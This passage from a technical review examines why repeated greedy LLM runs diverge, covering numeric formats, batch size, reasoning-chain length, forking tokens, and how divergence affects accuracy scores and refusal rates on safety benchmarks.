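The last row shows a different kind of failure. In this model and two other Qwen models, FP16 produced invalid values inside the network, probably because FP16 cannot hold numbers above 65,504, while BF16 can. The disturbance was therefore large, and these models often diverged within the first few tokens. The link between divergence and near-ties holds only when both formats can carry out the calculation properly.

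### From two formats to repeated runs in one format

Repeated runs of the same prompt on a BF16 server could diverge much less often than the 59% rate measured between formats. Changing the format alters the arithmetic at every step and even the stored weights, whereas changing the batch size often leaves the logits unchanged.

The relationship between the margin and the disturbance should carry over. Chu and colleagues found that flips caused by batching usually involve two nearly tied tokens, which supports this because their runs used a single format. Yuan and colleagues provide further support. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the 500 competition problems in MATH500 under their 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, then compared the 12 texts for each problem.

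| Format used in all 12 setups | Problems with any difference | Average position of the first difference |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 78% | token 38 |
| FP16 | 36% | token 285 |
| FP32 | 9% | token 1,510 |

Smaller rounding errors made the splits rarer and later, as expected if fewer steps have margins small enough for rounding to change the chosen token. The percentages are higher than the chance that a given pair of runs will differ, because a problem counts as split if even one of the 12 texts differs from the others.

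### Do larger batches make runs less stable?

The two studies that measured the effect of batch size on token probabilities reached opposite conclusions. Fu and colleagues found that variation grew as batch size increased from 2 to 16, in every model and on every accelerator they tested. Yuan and colleagues tested sizes of 8, 16 and 32 and wrote that variation was "consistently" lower with larger batches.

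The results disagree partly because the experiments varied different things. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the differences came from the other questions in the batch, whereas Yuan and colleagues compared different hardware at each batch size and measured how much it changed the top token's probability. Larger batches could increase the effect of the other questions and reduce the effect of the hardware, in which case both results would be correct.

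Yuan and colleagues' trend is also weaker than "consistently" implies. In BF16, the variation was lower at a batch size of 32 than at 8 in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, usually by about a tenth. The two studies overlap only between batch sizes of 8 and 16, where Yuan and colleagues' results show little sign of a trend, with the variation falling in 12 combinations and rising in 8.

To explain their own results, Fu and colleagues suggest that larger batches bring more competition for memory and more varied patterns of parallel work, while Yuan and colleagues suggest that smaller batches need more sequential steps, which accumulate more error. Neither team tested its explanation. There may be no general rule, because kernels change how they split a sum at particular sizes, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's uneven results suggest. This evidence gives evaluators no good reason to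 choose a large or a small batch for stability.

### How far the evidence reaches

All these measurements come from fairly small open models. Du and colleagues tried their repair on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and measured divergence without trying the repair on a model with 12 billion. The largest model Fu and colleagues used also had 12 billion parameters, and Yuan and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion. Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman experiment shows that runs of a model with 235 billion parameters can diverge too, but its counts of distinct texts don't show how large the margins were where the runs split.

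There is some reason to expect the same mechanism in larger models. Fu and colleagues compared four versions of Gemma3, with between 270 million and 12 billion parameters, and found that the probabilities varied by similar amounts in all of them. But they ran every model on a single chip, which they expected to be the most stable case. Larger models usually need several GPUs, and splitting the calculation among them adds another source of variation. The comparison also doesn't show how often near-ties occur in much larger models, which affects the divergence rate as much as rounding does.

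In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny change may also send a token through a different sub-network. This could change the logits enough to flip the model's choice of next token even when the margin is large. Du and colleagues tested one such model, OLMoE, which has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. The repair raised the share of matching texts from 34% to 44%. They take this to mean that changes of route are either rare or happen mostly at steps that already have small margins. However, the experiment doesn't show how many of the 56 prompts out of 100 that still diverged involved a change of route.

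Repeating these measurements on commercial frontier models would require recording the top logits at every step in more than one setup. The developers can do this, but outsiders often can't.

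## Why do long reasoning chains diverge more?

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens of intermediate text before they answer. Two runs can differ at any token, so a longer text gives them more chances to diverge. How much the extra length matters depends on how likely the runs are to diverge at each token and how that likelihood varies across the text.

### How small risks add up

Take two greedy runs of the same prompt. Let $h(t)$ be the probability that they choose different tokens at step $t$, given that they have matched up to that point. The runs still match after $T$ tokens only if they chose the same token at every step, so the chance that they have diverged by then is

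$$P(T) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr)$$

The steps don't have to be independent, because each $h(t)$ is already conditional on the earlier steps matching. When the individual risks are small, the formula is close to $1-e^{-H}$, where $H$, the total risk, is the sum of all the $h(t)$.

The simplest case is a constant risk. The table gives the chance of divergence for three rates.

| Length | 1 flip per 100,000 tokens | 1 per 10,000 | 1 per 500 |
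|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 0.5% | 5% | 63% |
| 10,000 tokens | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 30,000 tokens | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

If each token has a 0.0001 chance of causing divergence, a short answer will usually repeat exactly, but a 30,000-token chain almost never will. The chance of divergence grows almost in proportion to length at the lowest rate, while at the highest rate most pairs of runs have already diverged by token 500, so further length can add little to that chance. The highest rate is realistic for some comparisons, since it is close to the 0.19% of positions at which batching changed the top token in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's FP16 test of a small model.

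### The risk falls as the text goes on

In practice, the risk that two runs diverge at a given token is not constant. Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama on 100 school maths problems in both BF16 and FP16, and report when each of the 59 diverging pairs split. Dividing the number of splits in each stretch of text by the number of pairs that still matched gives a rough risk per token.

| Stretch of the answer | Pairs still matching at the start | Pairs that split | Approximate risk per token |
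|---|---|---|---|
| First 11 tokens | 100 | 14 | 1.4% |
| Next 40 | 86 | 19 | 0.6% |
| Next 50 | 67 | 15 | 0.5% |
| Remainder, up to token 256 | 52 | 11 | 0.15–0.35% |

The last row is a range because answers ended at different lengths. The counts are small, but the risk at the start is at least four times the risk at the end.

Two things could produce this pattern. First, the opening of an answer may offer more close choices because there are many ways to begin. Consistent with this, TinyLlama's average top-two margin at the first token was only 0.70. Second, some prompts may be more likely than others to produce diverging runs. For example, if half of all prompts have a 1% risk of divergence per token and the other half have a 0.1% risk, the average risk starts at 0.55%. After 200 tokens, 13% of the higher-risk pairs still match, compared with 82% of the lower-risk pairs. The average risk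 among the remaining pairs has then dropped to 0.23%, although no prompt's own risk has changed.

If the risk of diverging at each token falls as the text gets longer, extra length can matter much less than the constant-rate formula predicts. Du and colleagues expected longer chains to diverge more, and tested this on 50 competition problems from MATH500 with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Answers averaged about 600 tokens for TinyLlama and about 440 for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with about 170 on the school problems. A constant risk per token would have cut the share of identical texts to about 4% for TinyLlama and 5% for Llama. Instead, the share barely changed, from 41% to 44% for TinyLlama and from 31% to 30% for Llama.

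With 50 problems, these percentages are uncertain by about 13 points either way, which still rules out 4% or 5%. But the short and long answers were to different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Neither model was trained to write reasoning chains, and 600 tokens is short for one. The result is good evidence against a constant risk, but it doesn't show what happens over 10,000 tokens.

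### What one flip does to the rest of the text

After the split, the two runs are continuing different texts, so they can stay apart without any further rounding differences. If one run begins a solution with "Let" and the other with "First", the "Let" run may define a variable while the other lists cases, which leads to different choices later in each solution.

In Du and colleagues' test on school problems, 24 of the 59 diverging pairs ended at different lengths. The average difference was 34 tokens and the largest was 236, with answers limited to 256 tokens.

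Length therefore matters even when the split comes early. If two runs split at token 65 of a 5,000-token chain, about 99% of the chain comes after the split. Two short answers that split at the same token have much less text left in which to diverge.

### Four models under twelve setups

The largest body of evidence on long chains comes from Yuan and colleagues' greedy runs under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, six on Nvidia's A100 GPU and six on its L40S. They ran two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and two ordinary chat models from the same families, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested each model on five sets of problems: AIME'24 (30 hard competition maths problems), MATH500, and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

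The team calculated each model's accuracy in every setup, then took the standard deviation of the 12 results, in percentage points. If the setup made no difference, the standard deviation would be zero.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-Llama (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
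| Qwen2.5 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

On the three programming tests in BF16, the spread was 1.2 to 2.3 points for the reasoning models and 0.4 to 1.4 for the others. In FP32 it never exceeded 0.8 points for any model on any test.

The paper's abstract describes the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", but that figure is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst setups is larger. In the six A100 setups alone, DeepSeek-Qwen solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems in BF16, but 13 in all six in FP32. On MATH500, its BF16 score ranged from 427 to 443 out of 500.

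Answer lengths varied much more. For each problem, Yuan and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of answer length, in tokens, across the 12 setups, then averaged these standard deviations over the problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen (reasoning) | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| DeepSeek-Llama (reasoning) | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 | 4,015 | 2,518 | 146 |
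| Qwen2.5 | 211 | 48 | 0 | 53 | 15 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 | 119 | 50 | 0 | 124 | 41 | 3 |

The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048, so it is fairer to compare the spreads as a share of each model's limit. On AIME in BF16, the spread is about 28% of the limit for both reasoning models, 10% for Qwen2.5 and 6% for Llama-3.1. A spread of 9,000 tokens could arise if a model sometimes used several thousand tokens on a problem and sometimes reached the limit on the same one. Variation this large could hide a real difference in how many tokens two models use to reason, or create a false one.

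### When the length shows

The share of MATH500 problems on which at least one of the 12 texts differed, and the average position of the token where the texts first split, show where length matters.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen (reasoning) | 99.6%, token 65 | 86.0%, token 395 | 5.8%, token 1,826 |
| DeepSeek-Llama (reasoning) | 100%, token 77 | 87.8%, token 463 | 6.0%, token 1,855 |
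| Qwen2.5 | 90.2%, token 104 | 37.6%, token 268 | 1.8%, no position given |
| Llama-3.1 | 77.6%, token 38 | 36.0%, token 285 | 9.2%, token 1,510 |

For DeepSeek-Qwen, the paper's main text reports rates of over 90% in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32, while its appendix reports the 99.6% and 5.8% shown here. The two FP32 figures can't both be right for the same set of runs, but each is a small fraction of the BF16 rate.

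In BF16, nearly all the texts diverge within roughly the first hundred tokens, whether or not the model writes long chains. The thousands of extra tokens that reasoning models write mostly come after that point, so they can do little to raise the share of problems on which runs diverge, but they give the texts more tokens in which to differ.

With FP16, which has smaller rounding errors than BF16, more than 85% of the reasoning models' answers diverged, compared with under 40% of the chat models'. Converted with the formula, the total risk was 4.2 times as high for the reasoning model in the Qwen family and 4.7 times as high in the Llama family. Across the five tests, divergence rates ranged from 86% to 100% for the reasoning models and from 16% to 73% for the chat models. This difference probably explains why switching from BF16 to FP16 narrowed the accuracy spread in all ten combinations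 of chat model and test, but in only seven of the ten for reasoning models. The switch makes flips rarer, but one can still occur in a chain of several thousand tokens.

The FP32 results are mixed on MATH500, where Llama-3.1 diverged more often than either reasoning model. On the hard programming problems, 24% and 30% of the reasoning models' answers diverged, compared with 0% for Qwen2.5 and 7% for Llama-3.1. The reasoning models' answers split on average at tokens 5,808 and 3,833, which the chat models could not reach because their answers were limited to 2,048 tokens. These late splits are the clearest sign that length itself gives answers more chances to diverge, although the models also differ in training.

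### Is the AIME result just a small test?

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. A 9.15-point spread might therefore reflect the small size of the test more than the instability of the model.

Statistics gives a way to check. Let $p_i$ be the share of setups in which a model would solve problem $i$. If the problems vary independently, the standard deviation of the score on $n$ problems is

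$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\,\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

where the bar means the average over the problems. If two tests have equally unstable problems, their spreads differ only by the square root of the ratio of their sizes. DeepSeek-Qwen's spread on MATH500 was 1.04 points in BF16. Multiplying by $\sqrt{500/30}$, or about 4.1, gives 4.2 points for a test of 30 such problems. The small number of problems therefore explains a large part of the difference between 1.04 and 9.15, but not all of it.

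There is reason to doubt the remainder, though. Since $p(1-p)$ can't exceed 0.25, the largest spread the formula allows for 30 problems is 9.13 points, which requires the model to have even odds on every one. The measured spread is slightly above that. A model is unlikely to have even odds on all 30 problems, so either results on different problems varied together or the 12 results happened to be unusually scattered. Chance is a plausible explanation because a standard deviation calculated from 12 results is imprecise. If the scores follow a bell curve, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.5 to 15.5 points.

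The same scaling predicts too much spread for the other three models in BF16. It predicts 6.5 points for DeepSeek-Llama (actual 4.6), 3.4 for Qwen2.5 (actual 1.7) and 3.8 for Llama-3.1 (actual 1.9). The two chat models solve few AIME problems in any setup, so their scores move little, which also exaggerates their contrast with the reasoning models. MATH500 is a better guide to how much the spreads in accuracy differ. On that test, the BF16 spreads were 1.0 and 1.6 points for the reasoning models and 0.8 and 0.9 for the chat models, a much smaller gap than on AIME.

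### More tokens, larger errors or closer choices?

Long reasoning chains could diverge more because they have more tokens, because rounding errors build up along the way, or because the model is less certain at each step.

Yuan and colleagues favour the explanation that small errors accumulate as the model generates tokens. Other measurements give this only limited support. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that a token's position in the text had little effect on the size of the disturbance. In Yuan and colleagues' own BF16 results, the top token's probability typically varied across hardware by 0.27 to 0.59 percentage points in all four models, with no clear difference between the reasoning models and the others. However, they measured this only until the texts split, so the BF16 results cover mainly the first hundred tokens. Errors do accumulate to some extent, since many of TinyLlama's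 later flips depended on errors stored in the cache, but nothing here suggests that this is the main reason long chains diverge.

Reasoning models may also diverge more because their leading tokens are closer in probability. Yuan and colleagues plotted the gap between the probabilities of the two leading tokens and found that it was often very small in reasoning models. Du and colleagues compared DeepSeek's reasoning models with Qwen2.5 chat models of the same sizes, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In the reasoning models, the share of steps with a margin below 0.001 was 1.7 times as high, and the share of identical BF16 and FP16 texts was 10 to 15 percentage points lower. Both kinds of model were limited to 256 tokens, so chains of thousands of tokens can't explain the difference. Du and colleagues attribute it to reasoning having more uncertain intermediate steps.

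This comparison would separate the effect of length from that of confidence if its numbers were solid, but the paper has no table for it. Both 7-billion-parameter models also diverged on every school maths problem, which is inconsistent with a gap of 10 to 15 points. One passage describes the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-family models as diverging on every problem too. The comparison may come from other prompts or an earlier set of runs. For now, the factor of 1.7 is a rough indication from small models that had trouble with FP16 anyway.

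Even if it is right, length has the larger effect at low flip rates. If the risk starts at 0.0001 per token and rises in proportion to the number of near-ties, then 1.7 times as many near-ties would raise it to 0.00017.

| Length | Ordinary risk per token | 1.7 times the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| 10,000 tokens | 63% | 82% |

Closer choices between tokens raise the chance of divergence in a short answer by about 3 percentage points, while going from 500 to 10,000 tokens raises it by 58. Length would have a smaller effect if the risk of divergence at each token fell along the chain, as it did in the MATH500 test with TinyLlama.

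### Hosted models and agents

Researchers had linked length to inconsistency before the work on reasoning chains. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. For each model and task, they counted the questions on which all ten texts were identical and those on which all ten final choices agreed. Both counts tended to be lower where answers were longer, including within each model.

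Yuan and colleagues cite this correlation to explain why reasoning models are less consistent, but it isn't strong enough evidence for that explanation. Atil and colleagues did not ask the models to reason step by step, and when the prompt included worked examples, longer answers also went with lower accuracy. Harder tasks may have led to both longer and less stable answers. For the same reason, the correlation doesn't justify their suggestion that companies limit output length to make models more consistent and more accurate. With a reasoning model, a tight limit could cut off the chain before it reached an answer.

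Newer commercial models are harder to test because users often can't turn off random sampling. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for the same 43 software requirements in three separate runs. About 96% of the test cases were valid each time, but the number of valid cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements. Random sampling and rounding could both have contributed, and the experiment did not vary the length of the reasoning.

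The formula also applies to whole steps in agents, which are systems that call a model repeatedly and act on its output. Atil and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that relies on four model decisions in a row. If each decision repeats 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four will repeat $0.95^4$, or about 81%, of the time.

Agents have an advantage over single reasoning chains because ordinary software can run between their steps. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) distinguishes variation in a model's output from variation in the process that uses it, and argues that controlling the process doesn't require every model call to repeat exactly. If two runs word a refund request differently but the software records the same customer and amount, the next step can start from the same record in both. A single reasoning chain has no such checkpoint,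 so the model continues from whatever it has already written.

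## When does a changed token change the answer?

After a token changes, two runs write different text but may still give the same answer. The changed token can reword the same step or start a different line of reasoning.

### A ticket price

Suppose we ask a model what a £20 ticket costs after its price rises by 10% and then falls by 10%. The rise takes the price to £22, and 10% of £22 is £2.20, so the correct answer is £19.80.

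The model has a near-tie between "The" and "After" as the opening word, but "The price rises to £22" and "After the rise, the price is £22" mean the same thing. It has another near-tie after "The fall is 10% of £", where the next token could be "22" or "20". If it chooses "22", the final price is £19.80, but if it chooses "20", the fall is £2 and the price returns to £20.

If the margins are equal, a rounding error is about as likely to flip one choice as the other. To compare the consequences, a researcher can fix the text up to each choice, insert each candidate in turn, and have the model finish the solution many times with random sampling. The results of 30 continuations might look like this:

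| Choice | Token inserted | Runs ending in £19.80 | Runs ending in £20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening word | The | 21 | 9 |
| Opening word | After | 20 | 10 |
| Number after "10% of £" | 22 | 29 | 1 |
| Number after "10% of £" | 20 | 2 | 28 |

A forking token is one whose choice substantially changes the distribution of final answers. The number is a forking token, but the opening word is not. The definition depends only on this effect, so even a punctuation mark can be a forking token.

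An answer can also change after a flip that is not a fork, so a changed answer alone does not show that the flipped token was a fork. In this example, the chance of ending in £19.80 is 70% for a run that opens with "The" and 67% for one that opens with "After". If the later choices are independent, two such runs will disagree about 43% of the time. Two sampled runs that both open with "The" would disagree 42% of the time, so the different opening words add almost nothing to the disagreement. The answer was still undecided when the runs diverged, and it depended on the later choices in each run.

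### Measuring forks in GPT-3.5

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied this method to GPT-3.5. They took one answer to each question as the base text. At every position, they inserted each of up to ten candidate tokens that had a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. This required about a million tokens per question, so they tested only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

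Let $q_{t,w}(a)$ be the estimated probability of final answer $a$ when token $w$ is at position $t$. The distance between two candidates $w$ and $w'$ is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_a \bigl(q_{t,w}(a)-q_{t,w'}(a)\bigr)^2}$$

With only two possible answers, this distance is $\sqrt{2}$ times the difference in the probability of either one. The paper's main threshold of 0.6 therefore corresponds to a difference of at least 42 percentage points. In the ticket problem, the distance is 0.05 for the opening word and 1.27 for the number.

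The team also took a probability-weighted average over the candidates at each position and used a statistical model to look for abrupt changes in this average along the base text. The share of questions with at least one such change varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Questions with an abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of names (LastLetter) | 63% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 43% |
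| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Multiple-choice maths (AQuA) | 30% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 27% |
| Choosing a story's ending (StoryCloze) | 7% |
| Tracking a coin (CoinFlip) | 0% |

In one HotpotQA question, the model first had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the model wrote "Mia", the first name of a different actress. After that, nearly every continuation ended in the wrong answer. In a GSM8K question, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. Both answers are wrong, so the score is the same either way.

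Under greedy decoding, a rounding error can switch the branch only at a token that is both a fork and a near-tie, and some forks are not near-ties. In one physics question, the model wrote an equation that gives the correct answer, 8.9, but then began the next number with "9" and wrote 9.8. The token "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%, so random sampling would often pick "8". At a temperature of 1, however, those probabilities imply a logit gap of 0.62, which is about 17 times the typical change that Du and colleagues measured in TinyLlama.

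Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the probability that a sampled run avoids every alternative token that would move the answers by more than the threshold. The averages for the seven tasks ranged from 0.13 to 0.33, which would mean that most sampled runs take at least one of these alternatives. These estimates may be too low. The average for CoinFlip was 0.20, although none of its questions had an abrupt change. According to the paper, the model stays confident in one answer throughout on most questions without such a change. If nearly all continuations from a point reach the same answer, the likely alternatives at that point must usually reach it too, because they are among those continuations.

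One possible cause is that Bigelow and colleagues weight each continuation by its probability, although random sampling already produces likely continuations more often. Over 100 tokens, a text with an average probability of 0.9 per token would get about 130,000 times the weight of one averaging 0.8, so one or two of the 30 continuations could determine the estimate. The individual examples are better evidence that forks exist than the survival figures are of how common forks are.

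### Does high entropy identify forks?

Researchers have used entropy as a substitute for testing whether a token is a fork, because entropy can be computed from a single run and the test takes many continuations. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition maths problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and the top 20% were above 0.672. If the paper uses natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.672 is about 0.97 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit of a fair coin toss.

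The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because", which often begin a new step. Those with the lowest tended to complete a word or a mathematical expression. The team labelled the top 20% "forking tokens" because of their entropy, not because a test showed that replacing them changes the answer.

Two experiments show that these tokens matter as a group. When the team lowered the temperature only at high-entropy tokens, accuracy fell more than when they lowered it only at the other tokens. They also trained models by reinforcement learning, using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy for updates. Compared with training on every token, this raised Qwen3-32B's score from 55.8% to 63.5% on AIME'24 and from 45.6% to 56.7% on AIME'25. For Qwen3-8B, the gains were only about one point. Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse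 results. Neither experiment shows that a particular high-entropy token changes the answer.

In fact, most of them can't be strong forks, for a mathematical reason. Let $q$ be the chance that a sampled run will end in the correct answer, given the text so far. It starts at some value $q_0$ and ends at 0 or 1. Each new token can raise or lower it, but the average change is zero, because $q$ is already an average over the possible next tokens. For any process of this kind, the expected squares of the changes add up to

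$$q_0(1-q_0) \le 0.25$$

When the model chooses between two equally likely tokens that lead to success rates 40 points apart, $q$ moves by 20 points either way, and the square of 0.2 is 0.04. A run can therefore contain at most $0.25/0.04$, or about six, such choices on average. In a chain of 10,000 tokens, nearly all of the 2,000 tokens in the top 20% by entropy must have smaller effects on whether the answer is correct.

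Direct comparisons also show that entropy flags too many tokens. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) identifies forks by generating continuations, and gives the choice between "company" and "company's" as an example that entropy wrongly flags. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most tokens that help to plan a solution were among the top 30% by entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had a planning role. Planning tokens are not necessarily forks either, since two plans can lead to the same answer.

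A fork can also have low entropy. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, to follow a chain of equations to a target variable. At the start, the model had to choose between two branches, only one of which led to the target. By the end of training, the models gave their chosen branch a high probability whether it was right or wrong, so the choice had low entropy.

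High entropy is correlated with forks but doesn't identify them. A high-entropy token may be only a choice between synonyms, and the model can also make a mistake where entropy is low.

### The first word of a reasoning chain

Nguyen and colleagues also tested reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, including versions with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They forced each model to begin its reasoning with a particular word, such as "Okay", "Let" or "To", and compared the results on four sets of maths problems. When the first word was "Okay" or "Alright", the models reasoned at much greater length, checked more of their steps and were more often correct.

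More checking did not always help. Starting with "Okay" greatly improved results on sums in unfamiliar number bases, but starting with "To" gave shorter reasoning and better results on questions about capital cities. The team suggests that the first word selects one of two styles the models learned from mixed training data, a direct style and one that involves going back to check the work.

This is good evidence that a word with little meaning of its own can be a forking token. It doesn't show how often the fork matters in ordinary use, because the researchers forced the words.

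### Same text, same answer or same score

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the token. Du and colleagues instead compared BF16 and FP16, where rounding differences changed the token. The results depend on what counts as agreement. Exact agreement requires identical text, answer agreement requires the same final answer, and correctness agreement requires only that both answers are right or both are wrong.

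On GSM8K, TinyLlama's paired outputs were identical for 41% of problems, and their final answers matched for 58%, so 17 of the 59 diverging pairs still ended with the same number and the other 42 ended with different numbers. Recomputing near-tied logits in FP32 raised answer agreement to 72%.

Some flips affected the numbers in a solution, since digits were eight times over-represented among the flipped tokens. A flipped digit can still be harmless, for example if the model only lists two quantities in a different order. Du and colleagues did not generate repeated continuations from the flipped tokens, so their results don't show how many were forks.

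The gap between how often the texts matched and how often the outcomes matched was wider on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems where each program either passes its tests or fails. Qwen2.5-3B produced identical texts for only 26.2% of the problems, but the test results matched for 97.6%. Programs can differ in variable names or comments and still do the same thing.

Qwen2.5-3B's 97.6% agreement on HumanEval isn't comparable with TinyLlama's 58% on GSM8K. Two HumanEval programs count as agreeing if both fail, even for different reasons, while two wrong GSM8K answers count only if they are the same number. Qwen2.5-3B solved about half of the HumanEval problems, and both programs failed in 78 of its 160 agreements.

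With weaker models, nearly all the agreement between runs can come from problems that both runs get wrong. TinyLlama's HumanEval results matched on every problem, although 68% of its texts differed, because it solved the same single problem in both formats and failed the rest. It solved at most about 4% of the GSM8K problems, so at least 54 of its 58 matching answers there were wrong.

### How opposite flips cancel

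Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 of 100 GSM8K problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16. Those totals suggest that the format hardly matters, but 19 problems changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The full breakdown follows from the totals and the two kinds of flip:

| | Correct in FP16 | Wrong in FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in BF16 | 18 | 9 |
| Wrong in BF16 | 10 | 63 |

The 9 losses and 10 gains almost cancel, leaving a change of one point. The model solved 37 problems in at least one format, but 19 of those in only one format. An evaluator who used a single run to list the problems this model can solve would get a substantially different list in the other format.

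In general, let $b$ be the number of items that are correct only in BF16 and $c$ the number correct only in FP16, out of $n$. Then

$$\text{share that flips} = \frac{b+c}{n}, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = \frac{c-b}{n}$$

If each flip is independent and equally likely to go either way, the change in accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. With 19 flips in 100 items, this is 4.4 percentage points. With 190 flips in 1,000 items, it is 1.4 points, even though the same share of items flipped. A larger benchmark therefore gives a steadier average without making the individual results any more stable.

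Flips can change a model's overall score when they don't cancel out. On HumanEval, all four of Qwen2.5-3B's flips favoured FP16, which raised the model's score from 50.0% to 52.4%. Four flips would all go the same way by chance one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that FP16 is better for code.

Llama-3.2-3B solved 66 of the 100 GSM8K problems in BF16 and 66 in FP16, and only 2 flipped, one in each direction. This is weak evidence that better models flip less, because the two tests also differed in other ways. Llama-3.2-3B received its prompts in the chat format it was trained on and could write up to 512 tokens, while Qwen2.5-3B received a bare instruction to solve the problem step by step. With a bare prompt, Llama-3.2-3B solved only 24 problems in BF16 and 20 in FP16. Du and colleagues don't report how many flipped in that test, which would have been the fairer comparison with Qwen2.5-3B.

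## Are difficult and borderline items the unstable ones?

Qwen2.5-3B got the same result in BF16 and FP16 on 81 of 100 school maths problems, mostly because 63 of them were too hard for it and it failed both times.

An item is one question, task or prompt in an evaluation. Its pass rate, $p$, is the probability that a run on it succeeds, or shows whatever behaviour the evaluator is testing for. Give each run a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The average score is $p$, and so is the average squared score, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. The variance from run to run is therefore

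$$p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

If runs are independent, the chance that two of them disagree is twice this.

| Pass rate | Variance | Chance that two runs disagree | Chance that five runs don't all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 94% |
| 0.98 | 0.0196 | 3.9% | 9.6% |

A difficult item has a low pass rate, and a borderline item has a pass rate well away from 0 and 1. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) uses the pass rate as a difficulty score, so easier prompts score higher. The hardest items on that scale are as stable as the easiest, because items at either end get the same result on every run.

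Harder items are often less stable for a strong model, which may be why people expect hard items to be unstable. If a model passes nearly everything, its harder items have pass rates of 0.8 or 0.6 instead of 0.98, so their results vary more between runs. Once the pass rate drops below one half, further difficulty makes the results more stable. The same problem can be borderline for one model, hopeless for a smaller one and trivial for a larger one.

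### Refusals in four small models

Borderline items matter especially in safety tests, which measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first released in December 2025) tested four open models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters on 876 such requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. The requests were all direct, with no added text designed to defeat a refusal. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 responses. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

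Over all 20 responses, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. The table shows the share with more than one label across the five seeds at each temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
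| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The flips at temperature zero must come from numerical nondeterminism or from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1 and so could label the same text in different ways. Larsen separated the two causes as far as the data allowed, using the requests for which a model wrote the same text all five times. Llama 3.1 8B did this for 643 of the 876 requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 154. The judge labeled identical texts differently for 1 of the 643 Llama requests and 9 of the 154 Qwen requests.

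Those nine cases are the minimum number of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips caused by judge noise, because the check covers only requests with five identical texts. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would have caused about 51 of the 81. Llama's figure is much less affected by judge noise. Of its roughly 45 flips at temperature zero, 44 were among the 233 requests where the texts differed, so about one in five of those requests also had differing labels.

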